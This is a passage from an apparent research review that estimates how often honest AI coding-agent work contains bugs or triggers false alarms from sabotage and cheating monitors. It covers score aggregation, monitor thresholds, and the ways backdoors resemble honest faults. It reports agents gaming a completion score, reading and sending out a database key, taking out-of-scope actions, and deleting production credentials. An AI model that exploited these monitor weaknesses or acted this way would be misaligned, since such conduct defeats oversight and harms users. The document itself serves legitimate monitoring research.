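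Static analysis tools can find problems before anyone reports a bug, by searching code for known patterns without running it. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, ran such tools on the files changed in 302,579 AI-written commits, before and after each commit, and kept the warnings that appeared on changed lines. At least one new issue appeared in 9.1% of the commits. But 89.3% of the issues were code smells, such as unused variables or code that catches every error and ignores it. These make a program harder to maintain without necessarily making it wrong, and some would count as harmless oddities.

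About 0.5% of commits (1,650) introduced a correctness issue. In one of them, Devin, another coding agent, passed a variable called `cache` to a function without defining it. Running that line would crash the program, and the maintainer took 42 days to fix the bug. Another 1.7% of commits introduced a possible security issue. Two of the researchers checked 99 issues of all kinds by hand and found that 85.9% were real.

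The 0.5% is far too low to be the share of commits with bugs, because static analysis rarely detects code that runs smoothly but gives the wrong answer. Such errors are common. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 126 studies and found that functional bugs were one of the two most commonly reported kinds.

### Working code with security holes

Honest security holes matter most for monitoring because they are the bugs that most resemble backdoors. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built SusVibes, a benchmark of 200 tasks based on such holes. For each task, they took a real project as it was before a commit that repaired a security hole, and removed the whole feature containing the hole. An agent then had to rewrite the feature. They ran the project's ordinary tests on the result, along with the security tests that developers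 had added with the repair.

SWE-agent, an open-source agent program, produced working code for 61% of the tasks when it used Claude 4 Sonnet. Every task included a reminder to pay attention to security, but only 10.5% of the solutions were both working and secure, so 82.8% of the working ones had a security hole. When the researchers named the type of weakness to avoid, the share of solutions that were both working and secure stayed at 10.5%, and the share that worked fell to 56%.

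One task was to write the function Django uses to check passwords. The secure version takes about the same time whatever the stored password looks like. The agent's version returned immediately if the stored password was unusable, and an attacker could measure the difference in time to find out which usernames exist. An ordinary test would still pass, because the function returns the right answer.

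Zhao, Wang and colleagues chose tasks in which people had already made a security mistake, so the 82.8% is not a base rate for ordinary work. The original human code passed the ordinary tests and failed the security tests in every case. By that standard the agent did slightly better than the people. SusVibes establishes that passing a project's tests is weak evidence of security on tasks where a security mistake is easy to make.

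### How the chance of a fault grows with size

Even if agents were equally careful on every line, longer work would be more likely to contain a fault. Suppose that each line has the same small chance *p* of containing a fault that the tests miss, and that faults on different lines are independent. A piece of work with *n* lines then has no faults with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so

P(at least one fault) = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≈ 1 − e<sup>−*pn*</sup>.

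The table assumes 0.5 unseen faults per 1,000 lines, or *p* = 0.0005. Three of the lengths come from the benchmarks introduced earlier.

| Piece of work | Lines | Chance of at least one unseen fault |
|---|---|---|
| APPS solution (mean) | 18 | 0.9% |
| Longer puzzle solution | 50 | 2.5% |
| SWE-Bench Pro change (median, with tests) | 173 | 8.3% |
| CropChat change (median, with tests) | 411 | 18.6% |
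| Large change | 2,000 | 63% |

A 2,000-line change contains one fault on average. The chance that it contains at least one is only 63%, because some changes have two or more and others have none.

The assumption of independence fits the data poorly. Liu and colleagues counted 28,931 correctness issues, an average of 0.096 per commit. If these had occurred independently and at the same rate in every commit, about 9% of commits, or 27,600, would have had at least one. Only 1,650 did, and they averaged 17.5 issues each. This is partly because large commits have more room for issues. A single mistake can also produce many warnings, because the tools may flag every line that uses a missing definition. Warnings about undefined names make up 82% of the total.

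Faults cluster in the AtCoder audit too. The 589 buggy programs that Codex exposed came from 74 of the 106 problems, and the other 32 had none. If the buggy programs had been spread at random, each problem would have had between five and six on average, and probably no more than one problem would have had none. On some puzzles, many people make the same mistake and the official tests miss it.

When faults cluster, a smaller share of work contains any. Suppose the average is still 0.5 faults per 1,000 lines but faults come in groups of five. There is then one group per 10,000 lines, so the chance that a 2,000-line change contains at least one fault falls from 63% to 18%. For a 50-line solution, it falls from 2.5% to 0.5%. The larger change is still much more likely to be faulty, but a team that relied on the simple formula would expect too many faulty changes.

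However, the number of faults may grow faster than the number of lines if many faults occur where features interact, as they did in the *SpecBench* databases. Doubling the features from ten to twenty raises the number of pairs that can interact from 45 to 190.

Length also leaves much of the error rate unexplained. At the assumed fault rate, a 33-line change, the average in SWE-bench, would have a 1.6% chance of containing a fault, but about 11% of the plausible patches that Wang, Pradel and Liu studied were wrong. Reaching 11% at that length would require about 3.5 faults per 1,000 lines, seven times the rate assumed in the table. The assumed rate may be too low. Short changes to old code may also be harder to get right than their length suggests, and flawed task statements can cause additional failures.

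### Before and after review

Several of these figures describe code that developers had already accepted. A monitor would normally read the code earlier, after the agent has finished and tested its work but before anyone has reviewed it. The right base rate for setting a threshold is the rate of honest bugs at that point.

Agents remove many errors through their own testing before they commit code. Leith studied the complete session records for a 21,000-line tool that Claude wrote without any human code. In 14.3% of the steps in which the model generated code, the code contained a real error that the model's own tests later caught. The model fixed these errors before committing, so they don't appear in the project's history. This is only one project, but it suggests that a monitor scoring each edit as it happens would encounter many more bugs than one scoring the finished change.

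Human review removes more faulty code before it is merged. In the projects that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues studied, maintainers rejected about 23% of agents' pull requests and about 15% of people's. Bugs were only one of many reasons. One developer wrote that "Codex did a decent job, but I had to fix a lot", and eventually closed the request because the work was incomplete. The finding that agents' merged changes are no buggier than people's therefore applies to agents and reviewers working together. It also doesn't show whether real projects are more error-prone than puzzles, since both agents and people could make more mistakes in real projects.

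| Source | What was counted | How the bug was found | Share with a bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, AtCoder | Human solutions that passed the full official tests | New test inputs | 2.9% with one agent, 4.4% with five |
| Xie and colleagues, Codeforces | AI solutions that passed the sample tests | New test inputs | 10.6% |
| Leith | Steps in which an AI generated code, before any commit | The model's own tests | 14.3% |
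| Zhao, Wang and colleagues | Working AI solutions to tasks chosen for a past security hole | Security tests | 82.8% |
| Liu and colleagues | AI commits in public projects | Static analysis, correctness issues only | 0.5% |
| Khosravani and Mockus | Claude Code commits in public projects | Later reverts | 1.1% |

No pair of rows gives a fair comparison between puzzles and repository tasks, because none of these studies had the same model do both kinds of task with equally thorough checks on each. The 11% estimate for plausible SWE-bench patches is well above the AtCoder rates but almost the same as the rate for AI solutions that had passed only sample tests on Codeforces. The case that repository work contains more honest bugs therefore depends mainly on its greater size and on how easily its tests miss faults.

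Better models may change this. In *SpecBench*, stronger models had smaller gaps, although even the strongest still had one. Security has improved less. Using OpenHands, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced working code for 21.5% of SusVibes tasks and Gemini 3 Pro for 53.5%, but the share of tasks with code that was both working and secure rose only from 8.5% to 9.0%. The proportion of working solutions with a security hole rose from 60% to 83%, perhaps partly because the newer model was solving harder tasks.

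Newer models still have this problem. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) tested six frontier models on 450 tasks in October and found that their code usually worked but was rarely secure. Training might help. *SecureVibe* (2026) compared agents that wrote secure and insecure versions of the same features. Those that wrote the insecure versions were less than half as likely to plan and test for unstated security requirements. Training based on this finding raised scores on SusVibes by 10.9 points.

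A lower fault rate per line would reduce honest bugs only if tasks stayed the same size, and developers may well give better models larger tasks. In the formula, the chance of a fault depends only on the product *pn*, so a model with a tenth of the assumed fault rate that writes 20,000 lines instead of 2,000 still has a 63% chance of leaving at least one fault.

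## Why size, vague requirements and old code make honest work look suspicious

A monitor can give honest code a high score because the code has honest bugs, or because it looks odd even though it is correct. Correct code is more likely to look odd when the task is large, the requirements are vague or the agent has to build on old code. These causes probably change the scores in different ways, which matters to anyone trying to detect the change.

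Suppose a monitor's scores for honest puzzle code follow a bell curve with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, so that a threshold of 5.33 flags the top 1%. The false alarm rate would rise to about 3% if every score went up by half a point. It would also rise to about 3% if the standard deviation grew to 1.25 with the same mean, or if 2% of the pieces of code jumped to a score of 7 and the rest did not change, which would raise the mean by only 0.08. A researcher who compared only average scores would notice a general rise but could easily miss a wider spread or a longer upper tail.

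The studies in this section measured how honest work changes, or how often other kinds of detector flag it. None varied the size of a task, the vagueness of its requirements or the age of its code and measured the effect on suspicion scores for a coding agent's work. The claims below about scores are therefore inferences, though some are close to arithmetic.

### Size

Some monitors score every step of a session and then combine the scores. A natural rule is to keep the highest, because one malicious step is enough to make a session malicious. But every honest step then becomes another chance for a false alarm. If each step has a false alarm rate of *α* and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one alarm in *n* honest steps is

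1 − (1 − *α*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

At a false alarm rate of 0.1% per step, a session of 500 steps would have a 39% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.999<sup>500</sup>). A ten-step puzzle would have a 1% chance. Sessions with hundreds of steps are realistic. *LongRCA Bench* (2026), a benchmark for finding the step at which a long agent run went wrong, includes runs on SWE-bench Pro with a median of 257.5 recorded steps. At the same rate, a run of that length would have a 23% chance of a false alarm. Runs chosen for such a benchmark may be longer than usual.

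One harmless line can decide the score of a whole session. An agent adding an "About" page to a program might write this to display the current version:

```python
version = subprocess.run(["git", "rev-parse", "HEAD"],
                         capture_output=True, text=True).stdout
```

The code starts another program and captures its output, which malware also does. If the monitor gives this step a 6 and the other 499 steps a 2, the session gets a 6.

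Keeping the highest score from each session raises all session scores, since the highest of 500 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first ten. When a team monitors short and long sessions together, this also spreads the session scores out, because those of long sessions rise more.

The 39% figure assumes that false alarms are independent, which is unlikely. Steps in one session share a project, a task and a model's habits, so a false alarm on one step makes a false alarm on the next more likely. Correlation doesn't change the average of 0.5 false alarms per session (500 × 0.001), but as with faults, clustering means fewer sessions have any.

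| How the false alarms occur (500 steps, 0.1% per step on average) | Chance that a session has at least one |
|---|---|
| Never more than one per session | 50% |
| Independently | 39% |
| Only in one session in ten, where each step has an independent 1% chance | 9.9% |
| In fixed blocks of ten steps that all get the same verdict | 4.9% |
| On all 500 steps or none | 0.1% |

The case in which one session in ten produces all the alarms may be the most realistic, if some projects are messier than others. More than 99% of those sessions would trigger an alarm, so the auditors would keep returning to the same few projects.

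A detector built for another purpose shows that keeping the highest score can work well in testing and disappoint in use. Stamp (2022), in *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning*, looked for attackers' commands that misuse legitimate Windows programs. The detector scores each part of a command and keeps the highest score, which Stamp found more reliable than the lowest or the average. Its accuracy on test data averaged over 99%, and in a trial it caught all 83 malicious commands, some of which came from its training data. On a live stream of commands, however, it produced many more false alarms than Stamp expected. Stamp attributes this to the rarity of malicious commands among a huge number of harmless ones. That rarity explains why nearly all the alarms would be false, but Stamp gives no live false alarm rate, so we can't tell how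 much keeping the highest score contributed.

The calculation does not apply directly to a monitor that reads the finished change once and gives it a single score. But a large change still contains more that such a monitor could flag, including honest bugs, which are more likely in longer changes, and code with no obvious purpose.

In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) measured how much unneeded code agents write. They took 7,660 successful patches from 18 models, undid one block of changed lines at a time and reran the task's tests. If the tests still passed, they counted the block as unneeded. In their worked example, the only needed change fixes a date function that fails on empty text, but the agent also adds a type check and a logging line and renames a variable.

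On SWE-bench Verified, an average of 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer tasks in five programming languages, the average was 20%. DeepSWE patches also had about six times as many blocks, counting tests and documentation, so each patch would give a monitor far more unneeded code to check.

By the same method, 14% of the code blocks in developers' own patches were unneeded on SWE-bench Verified and 21% on DeepSWE, so unusual carelessness by agents does not explain the result. The increase seems to come from the tasks, or from tests that cover less of what the code does. Goel and colleagues treat their figures as upper limits because code that no test requires may still be useful.

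### Vague requirements

A monitor can compare a puzzle solution with a full statement of what the code should do. Many repository tasks have no such statement, even in curated benchmarks. In 2026 OpenAI audited the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro and published the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

An automated filter first checked the instructions, the tests and several models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then had the flagged tasks reviewed in two separate ways. In the first review, investigator agents based on Codex ran the tests and searched each project several times per task, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the 731. In the second, five experienced software engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the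 tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so neither figure includes broken tasks that the filter missed.

The audit sorted the flaws into four main kinds. The right-hand column of the table is an inference about monitoring and not part of the audit.

| Flaw | What is wrong | How honest work might look as a result |
|---|---|---|
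| Overly strict tests | They demand details that the statement never mentions | A correct patch fails and looks faulty |
| Underspecified prompt | It omits requirements that the hidden tests enforce and that nobody could reasonably infer | The agent's guess looks like an unrequested change |
| Low-coverage tests | They check too little of the feature, so incomplete fixes pass | A forgotten part looks like a deliberate omission |
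| Misleading prompt | It points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | Code that does the right thing appears to defy the instructions |

The two paths differed most on low-coverage tests, which the engineers chose as the main flaw for 9.4% of all tasks and the agents for 4.1%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit of the whole benchmark that put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. The audit used a narrower criterion, counting only tasks that were ambiguous or had overly specific tests, some of which required the exact class names the developers had used.

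Some of this vagueness comes from turning project records into benchmark tasks. Developers wrote the original issues for each other and often settled the details in long discussions that the benchmark leaves out. A working programmer can ask about missing details, but a monitor that sees only the user's opening request usually lacks them too, because that request rarely does more than state the problem.

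When a user needs something but doesn't mention it, a thoughtful agent guesses what it is and writes code for it. A monitor that compares the change with the request then finds lines that match nothing the user asked for. A backdoor would also leave unmatched lines, because the user wouldn't have asked for that either.

*Adversarial Review* (2026) tests a system in which models criticise an agent's work. One task was to add a `header_rows` option to the code that writes tables in astropy, an astronomy library. An agent working alone solved it in 24 lines. In the system with critics, a reviewing model asked what would happen if the user called `read()` separately. The question was sensible, since someone who writes a table with extra header rows may want to read it back. The agent then deleted an existing setting, `start_line=3`, and wrote a new `read()` method, and the 32-line patch failed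 the hidden tests. A monitor that had only the issue and the patch would see a deleted setting and a new way of loading data, neither of them requested in the issue.

Guesses like this are common, and many of them are right. Goel and colleagues had a model write small scripts to examine 3,559 of the unneeded blocks on SWE-bench Verified, then ran them on the agent's patch, the same patch without the block, and the developers' patch. Removing the block changed the program's behaviour in 89% of cases. In 35.5%, the developers' version behaved like the agent's full patch, so the agent had supplied something the developers also wanted but never tested. In 44.6%, the developers' version behaved as if the block were absent, so the block was a real unrequested change. A second model that judged a sample found fewer changes in behaviour, so the exact shares are uncertain. A monitor with only the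 issue and the tests would have trouble telling the two groups apart.

Vagueness also changes what honest agents do. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code on 76 harmless tasks, each with two prompts that differed only in whether they spelled out what the agent was allowed to do. Omitting these permissions raised the share of runs with an out-of-scope action from 0.0% to 17.1% for the model GLM-4.6 and from 3.9% to 15.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Qu and colleagues put these tasks together by hand to isolate the effect. In a larger set of 500 scenarios that also varied in other ways, the effect shrank to 2.6 percentage points for GLM-4.6. A related benchmark, *SNARE* (2026), recorded out-of-scope behaviour in 19.51% of 10,000 harmless runs, but it deliberately concentrated on the scenarios most likely to trigger such behaviour, so this is not a base rate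 for ordinary work.

As with faulty patches, a flag on such a run is a false alarm if the monitor is meant to catch sabotage, but not if it is meant to catch agents that do more than they were allowed to.

Vague requirements probably spread out the suspicion scores of honest solutions, because they allow more varied behaviour than exact requirements do, and some of it will look stranger than the rest. The average score could move either way. A monitor with nothing to compare the code against might rate it as more suspicious, but it might also rate it as less suspicious, because a change can hardly violate a requirement that nobody stated.

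### Old code

Most lines in an old project look unremarkable, but a few look terrible. An agent that edits one of the terrible ones can get a high suspicion score for code that someone else wrote years ago. Old code should therefore lengthen the upper tail of scores for honest work while leaving typical scores about the same.

Disabled checks are a good example because they leave visible traces. In *Quieting the Static*, Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis (2023) looked for instructions to ignore warnings in 1,425 Java projects that referred to either of two static analysis tools. They found such instructions in the configuration files of 168 projects and in the code of 91. In a sample of 708 instructions, the tool had been plainly wrong in only 4% to 5% of cases. Between 27% and 34% concerned real problems that the developers had left in place. Most of the rest silenced warnings that were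 technically accurate but called for no change, such as those in test code or automatically generated files.

So a disabled check in an old project is often a sign of an inherited fault, and one that somebody knew about. Some also mark workarounds. Among the warnings that developers silenced most often in the code were those about `Thread.sleep()`, which makes a program pause and which programmers use when they have no proper way to wait for something to finish. An agent reorganising a project might move a method like this one:

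```java
@SuppressFBWarnings("MDM_THREAD_YIELD")
void waitForServer() throws InterruptedException {
    Thread.sleep(5000);
}
```

All four lines appear as new in the record of the change. A monitor would see an agent turning off a warning and adding an unexplained five-second delay, although the agent only moved the code. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* that some warning suppressions are useless, and they warn that others may unintentionally hide later problems. An agent that deletes a useless suppression is tidying up, but its change still alters a safety check.

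Stored credentials are another hazard of old projects. Qu and colleagues cite the security company GitGuardian, which counted 12.8 million unique passwords, keys and other secrets leaked to public GitHub projects in 2023. An agent may have to load such a secret just to run a project's tests, and a thief would load it too. In one scenario that Qu and colleagues built, a user casually asked Claude Code to clean up a folder of five files. One of them, `.env.old`, contained the only copy of the credentials for a production database. Claude Code deleted all five. This was honest work in that nobody had asked for damage, but it was harmful, and the file's name made the mistake easy.

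Changes to existing projects also tend to mix several purposes. Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2020), in *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits*, had four people label each changed line in 3,498 bug-fixing commits from Java projects. They estimate that only 17% to 32% of the changes fixed the bug. Much of the rest was tests and documentation, which a monitor can probably recognise, but in production code 66% to 87% of the changes were part of the fix. The labellers actively disagreed about 11% of the lines, mostly over whether a change belonged to the fix. If people who have studied a commit sometimes disagree about this, a monitor will sometimes get it wrong too.

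Agents, too, combine several tasks in one pull request. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reports that nearly 40% of their pull requests did this, and that excessive size was among the top three reasons for rejection. A change to the login code described as "fix crash on empty file" can reasonably look suspicious to a monitor, even when nothing is wrong.

### Detectors on human projects

Security researchers have run detectors on honest human code for years, and their false alarms are a useful check on these inferences. *Anomalicious* (Gonzalez, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that looks for unusual commits on GitHub. The tool applies rules to the circumstances of each commit, such as how many files it changes, whether they include build or configuration files, and whether the author has edited them before. It ignores the code itself and flags any commit that breaks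 enough of the rules.

On 100 JavaScript projects with no known malicious commits, the tool flagged fewer than 1% of commits in 56 projects and fewer than 5% in 99. These rates make the tool look somewhat better than it is, because Gonzalez and colleagues tried eight settings on the same projects and kept the one that produced the fewest flags.

They then read all 34 flagged commits from Angular.js, a framework with 8,978 commits. Twenty were labeled "chore", which the project uses for routine maintenance such as updating a dependency. Only five changed the framework's own source code. In 29, the author was editing a file for the first time, and 26 touched a file that the tool classifies as sensitive. Most of the flags came from maintaining an existing project, which programming puzzles don't involve.

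Real attacks can look much like these chores. In 2018 someone hid a backdoor in event-stream, another JavaScript package, through a commit that changed two configuration files and touched more files than was usual for its author, whom the tool classified as trusted. The commit broke a third of the rules. Gonzalez and colleagues caught it because they had lowered the threshold to a third for their experiment on infected projects. The threshold of a half that they used on the 100 clean projects would have missed it. Even with the lower threshold, the tool found the malicious commit in only 8 of 15 projects, and in the three projects with more than 100 commits it flagged between 3.8% and 8.4% of all commits. In one project, two of the commits it flagged were ones that removed the malware.

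*Bad Snakes*, published in 2023, compared several malware scanners that read the code of packages from PyPI, the main public collection of Python software. According to Chainguard's *Hunting malware on package repositories*, which summarises the results, the scanners wrongly flagged between 15% and 97% of legitimate packages. The rates were higher when the scanners read all of a package's files instead of just `setup.py`, the script that runs during installation. The median number of alerts on a legitimate package was three or fewer for `setup.py` alone and between 10 and 85 for all Python files, depending on the scanner. The highest number of alerts on a single package was 145,799.

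Size is only part of the explanation. Many of the rules target behaviour that is suspicious in an installation script but normal elsewhere, such as contacting a server, so the scanners were also checking a different kind of code. The researchers also observed that a package with one alert often had many more. False alarms cluster within packages, as they probably do across the steps of an agent's session, so the formula for independent steps would overstate the share of packages with at least one false alarm.

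Later detectors have done much better. *MalGuard* (2025) scanned 64,348 newly uploaded packages and raised 144 alarms, of which 113 were correct, giving a false alarm rate of about 0.05%. Of the 31 false alarms, 25 were on small, harmless test demos that fetched web pages or ran other programs, and the other six were on pranks. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a detector tuned to a false alarm rate of 0.1%, which raised about two false alarms a day while scanning 91,949 packages over 37 days.

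The high rates in *Bad Snakes* were therefore partly due to crude rules. *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, by Guo, Liu and colleagues, puts the false alarm rate of existing tools at 15% to 30% and likewise attributes it to rules that cannot tell legitimate from malicious uses of the same function. A language model that understands the surrounding code should avoid many of these mistakes. But malicious packages are often malicious throughout, which makes them easier to separate from honest work than a single fault planted in an otherwise useful change. The low rates may therefore not carry over to planted faults.

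### What a repository can explain

A repository also contains evidence that can clear honest code of suspicion, and a puzzle has almost none. The project's history shows that the `Thread.sleep()` line is years old and that someone else wrote it. The other methods show whether such calls are normal in the project, and the tests show what the developers expect. If a monitor uses this evidence well, it could give honest repository code lower suspicion scores than equally strange honest puzzle code.

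Half of the flagged Angular.js commits mentioned an accepted pull request or an issue. Gonzalez and colleagues found these references very helpful for working out what a commit was for, but their tool did not use them. In OpenAI's audit, the investigator agents had access to each project because nearby code often resolves an ambiguity that looks serious in the task statement alone. After the agents had looked, 27.4% of tasks still seemed broken.

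Tests help least with code that has no obvious purpose, which is the code a monitor is most likely to flag. Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 small bugs in agents' patches and checked whether the tests the agents had added would catch them. The tests caught 73.2% of the bugs in needed code but only 31.2% of those in unneeded code.

More context can also hurt, as Anthropic found with its monitor for Claude Code. A monitor that reads the whole project from the start will come across more old workarounds and other oddities. If it instead flags a step first and then looks up the history of the lines involved, it can dismiss many of its flags without finding new oddities.

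Such a lookup would help most with old code, because a record of who wrote a line and when is usually available. It would help less with vague requirements, since only the user may know the missing detail. In long sessions, it would reduce the false alarm rate per step. If the lookup had an independent 90% chance of clearing each false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in 500 independent steps would fall from 39% to about 5%.

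## False alarm rates measured on honest agent work

Monitors tested on agents' honest work have flagged anywhere from none of it to more than half. The quality of the monitor explains much, but not all, of this range. One monitor's false alarm rate rose from 0% to 30%, with the same prompt and threshold, when it read a different agent's work on an easier version of the same task.

Most of the tests below involve agents that cheat to get a better score, and few involve sabotage. In both cases the monitor has to distinguish misconduct from ordinary mistakes, so the results are relevant to backdoors, though the exact rates may differ.

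### When honest agents fail

An agent that fails honestly can look like one that cheats, because both may appear to have done more than they did. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) studies this problem with a task in which an agent has to match four orders with delivery records, note how much of each order arrived, cite the right record and submit a report. The agent can see a score, the share of orders in its report that it has marked complete. It can raise the score dishonestly by dropping unfinished orders from the report or by marking an order complete without citing real evidence.

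Two scripted runs, each with six orders, show that an honest failure can get the same score as a manipulated run. In the first, the agent recorded all six orders from real evidence but got two quantities wrong and left some evidence out of a third entry. In the second, it did three orders properly and then marked all six complete. Both runs scored 100% with only half the orders correct. Kezendirane tells them apart by replaying the recorded actions, undoing any manipulation and recalculating the score. The second run's score drops to 50%, while the first stays at 100% because there is nothing to undo, so it counts as an honest failure. Because this method classifies actions, it can't distinguish a deliberate shortcut from confusion.

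The first study used 60 runs by Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They included 35 honest failures, 9 honest successes and 14 attempts at manipulation. Kezendirane had several models monitor the runs. With one prompt, the monitor was given a list of the two forbidden actions and filled in a checklist of where each occurred. With another, it answered separately whether the agent had completed the task and whether the agent had manipulated the score, and only the second answer counted.

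| Monitor | Prompt | Honest failures flagged | Honest successes flagged | Manipulation caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Checklist | 20 of 35 | 4 of 9 | 13 of 14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Two questions | 0 of 35 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Checklist | 1 of 35 | 0 of 9 | 6 of 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Two questions | 1 of 35 | 0 of 9 | 9 of 14 |

Changing the small monitor's prompt had much the same effect as raising its threshold, eliminating the false alarms but also most of the catches. With the two-question prompt, Gemini caught 9 attempts and raised one false alarm, while the small monitor caught 4. Gemini was also much better at the task itself, completing 9 of 10 ordinary runs, compared with 2 of 10 for Llama 3.1 8B. A model that cannot do a job may struggle to tell a mistake from a trick, although the two models differ in too many ways for this test to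 prove it. The sample is also small, so one flag in 35 is compatible with a true false alarm rate from about 1% to 15%.

The small monitor's perfect result was not repeated in a later study in the same paper. A still smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, worked on a version of the task with clearer instructions and three orders instead of four, producing 162 honest failures and 113 honest successes. With the two-question prompt and the same threshold, the 8B monitor flagged 48 of the failures (30%) and 29 of the successes (26%). Chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference, because if the true rate on the first set of failures had been 30%, the probability of no flags in 35 would have been less than one in 100,000 (0.7<sup>35</sup>). Kezendirane changed both the agent and the task, so either could be the cause. In either case, a team that had chosen its threshold on the first set would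 have expected almost no false alarms but would have had 77 in 275 honest runs.

In the later study, most of the false alarm rate was there even when the agent had done everything right. The monitor flagged failures more often than successes, by 4 percentage points with the two-question prompt and by 13 with the checklist. In 160 of the 162 failures, the agent had done correct work but forgotten to mark it complete, so its score was lower than it deserved. An inflated score therefore cannot have triggered those alarms. The monitor seems to have flagged ordinary work more or less indiscriminately, and fewer honest bugs would have reduced its false alarms only a little.

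Gemini's rate also varied. When it read the full log of actions with the two-question prompt, it flagged 3 of the 35 original failures (9%). On a new set of 25 scripted failures, each with two wrong entries and every order marked complete, it flagged 7 (28%). These samples are too small to measure the difference well, but every failure in the second set was of the kind that most resembles manipulation.

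More evidence helped neither monitor much. Kezendirane added a list of the changes each action had caused, such as which orders had left the report. With the checklist prompt, this raised the 8B monitor's false alarms from 10 to 20 of the 35 failures and its catches from 10 to 13 of 14. Gemini had no more false alarms than before but caught less. The list contained nearly everything a monitor needed to answer correctly, so the 8B monitor's difficulty was in using the evidence.

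The test involved no code, and both agents were far weaker than the ones developers use. It still gives reason to be wary of tests whose only honest examples are successful runs.

### What monitors flag in honest runs

In one such test, Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, gave Claude models programming puzzles that each asked for a single function, inside a sealed environment with no network connection. Some puzzles had altered tests that no correct program could pass. The rest were unaltered, and Ghosh counted any pass on those as honest. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 together produced 202 honest passes.

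Sonnet 5.5 also served as the monitor, looking for cheating on the tests. It read the full record of each of the 202 runs and flagged 5, or 2.5%. With a sample this size, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 6%. A set of fixed rules applied to the log also flagged 5 runs, and a simpler program that searched the record for suspicious words flagged 10.

The monitor flagged five runs, and the behavior it reported had occurred in all of them. In three, the puzzle was defective because a visible test contradicted the written description, and the agent had fitted its code to the test. In the other two, the agent had tried to install numpy, a common Python package for numerical work. The five runs that the rules flagged all contained attempts to use the network, which the operating system's counters confirmed.

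Given the agents' instructions, all of these are false alarms, and their causes suggest that larger tasks would produce more. Puzzles seldom need extra packages, so an attempt to install one stands out. Setting up an existing project usually involves installing several, so a monitor that treated each installation as suspicious would flag a lot of routine work. Contradictions between tests and descriptions are also far more common in repository benchmarks, judging by OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro.

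In a pilot, an earlier version of the rules flagged two of 57 honest runs, or 3.5%, which was above the 3% limit Ghosh had set in advance. It flagged one of them because the agent's program had a variable called `nc`, which is also the name of netcat, a tool for opening network connections. Short names like this are harmless in a puzzle with a handful of variables, but a large project has thousands of names, and some will match a rule's list of dangerous commands.

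Fixed rules did better in Kezendirane's test, where two of them caught all 14 attempts at manipulation and flagged one honest failure in 35. The rules specified exactly which two actions were forbidden. That agent had only ten possible actions, while an agent with a command line has no such short list of possible actions.

A larger set of honest runs comes from system administration, where agents do routine jobs on an existing machine through a command line. The set has 550 runs by Claude Opus 4.5 on 116 tasks, with about 24 steps per run. The agent received no instructions beyond the task itself. System administration is closer to repository work than puzzles are, because the agent has to deal with files, settings and credentials that were already there.

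Before releasing the runs, the makers had GPT-5.6 Sol score each one for suspicion, giving it descriptions of four kinds of sabotage to look for. They removed the 12 runs that scored 7 or more and generated replacements that passed the same check.

Nine of the twelve runs, spread over five tasks, had read a sensitive database key from the machine's settings. Some wrote the key into their solution, and others sent it with web requests. Some built an unneeded "sync" or "upload" feature that transmitted the key, or used the key where the task called for no credentials. These runs scored 8 or 9. The other three had installed packages from unauthorised addresses and scored between 7 and 9.

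An agent told to steal the key might have acted in much the same way. The makers reasoned that a good monitor should flag such runs, so labelling them benign would penalise it unfairly. Leaving them out is sensible for ranking monitors, but the remaining runs look somewhat less suspicious than the agent's ordinary work.

The check also provided a false alarm rate. GPT-5.6 Sol flagged 12 of the 550 original, unscreened runs, which is a rate of 2.2% if runs are judged honest by the agent's instructions. Six other models then monitored the screened set, and a few runs are missing because some of the models gave no usable answer.

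| Monitor | Honest runs flagged | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 13 of 547 | 2.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17 of 550 | 3.1% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 42 of 550 | 7.6% |
| Qwen3.6 Flash | 65 of 550 | 11.8% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 112 of 550 | 20.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 173 of 549 | 31.5% |

The highest rate is 13 times the lowest on practically the same runs. Out of 10,000 honest runs a week, Kimi K3 would send about 240 to auditors and GPT-5.6 Luna about 3,150. Size does not explain the order, since the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had fewer false alarms than the 27-billion-parameter one. The table does not rank the models by quality, because a monitor that hardly ever flags anything would also have a low rate. Part of the spread probably reflects how each model uses the scale, and a team could lower Luna's rate by raising its threshold.

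### Alerts in real traffic

In the controlled tests, researchers knew which runs were honest because they had written the instructions or could replay the actions, but nobody knows this for real sessions. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined about 8,600 real sessions, some from the public *SWE-chat* collection and the rest from Transluce, the research organisation that published the work.

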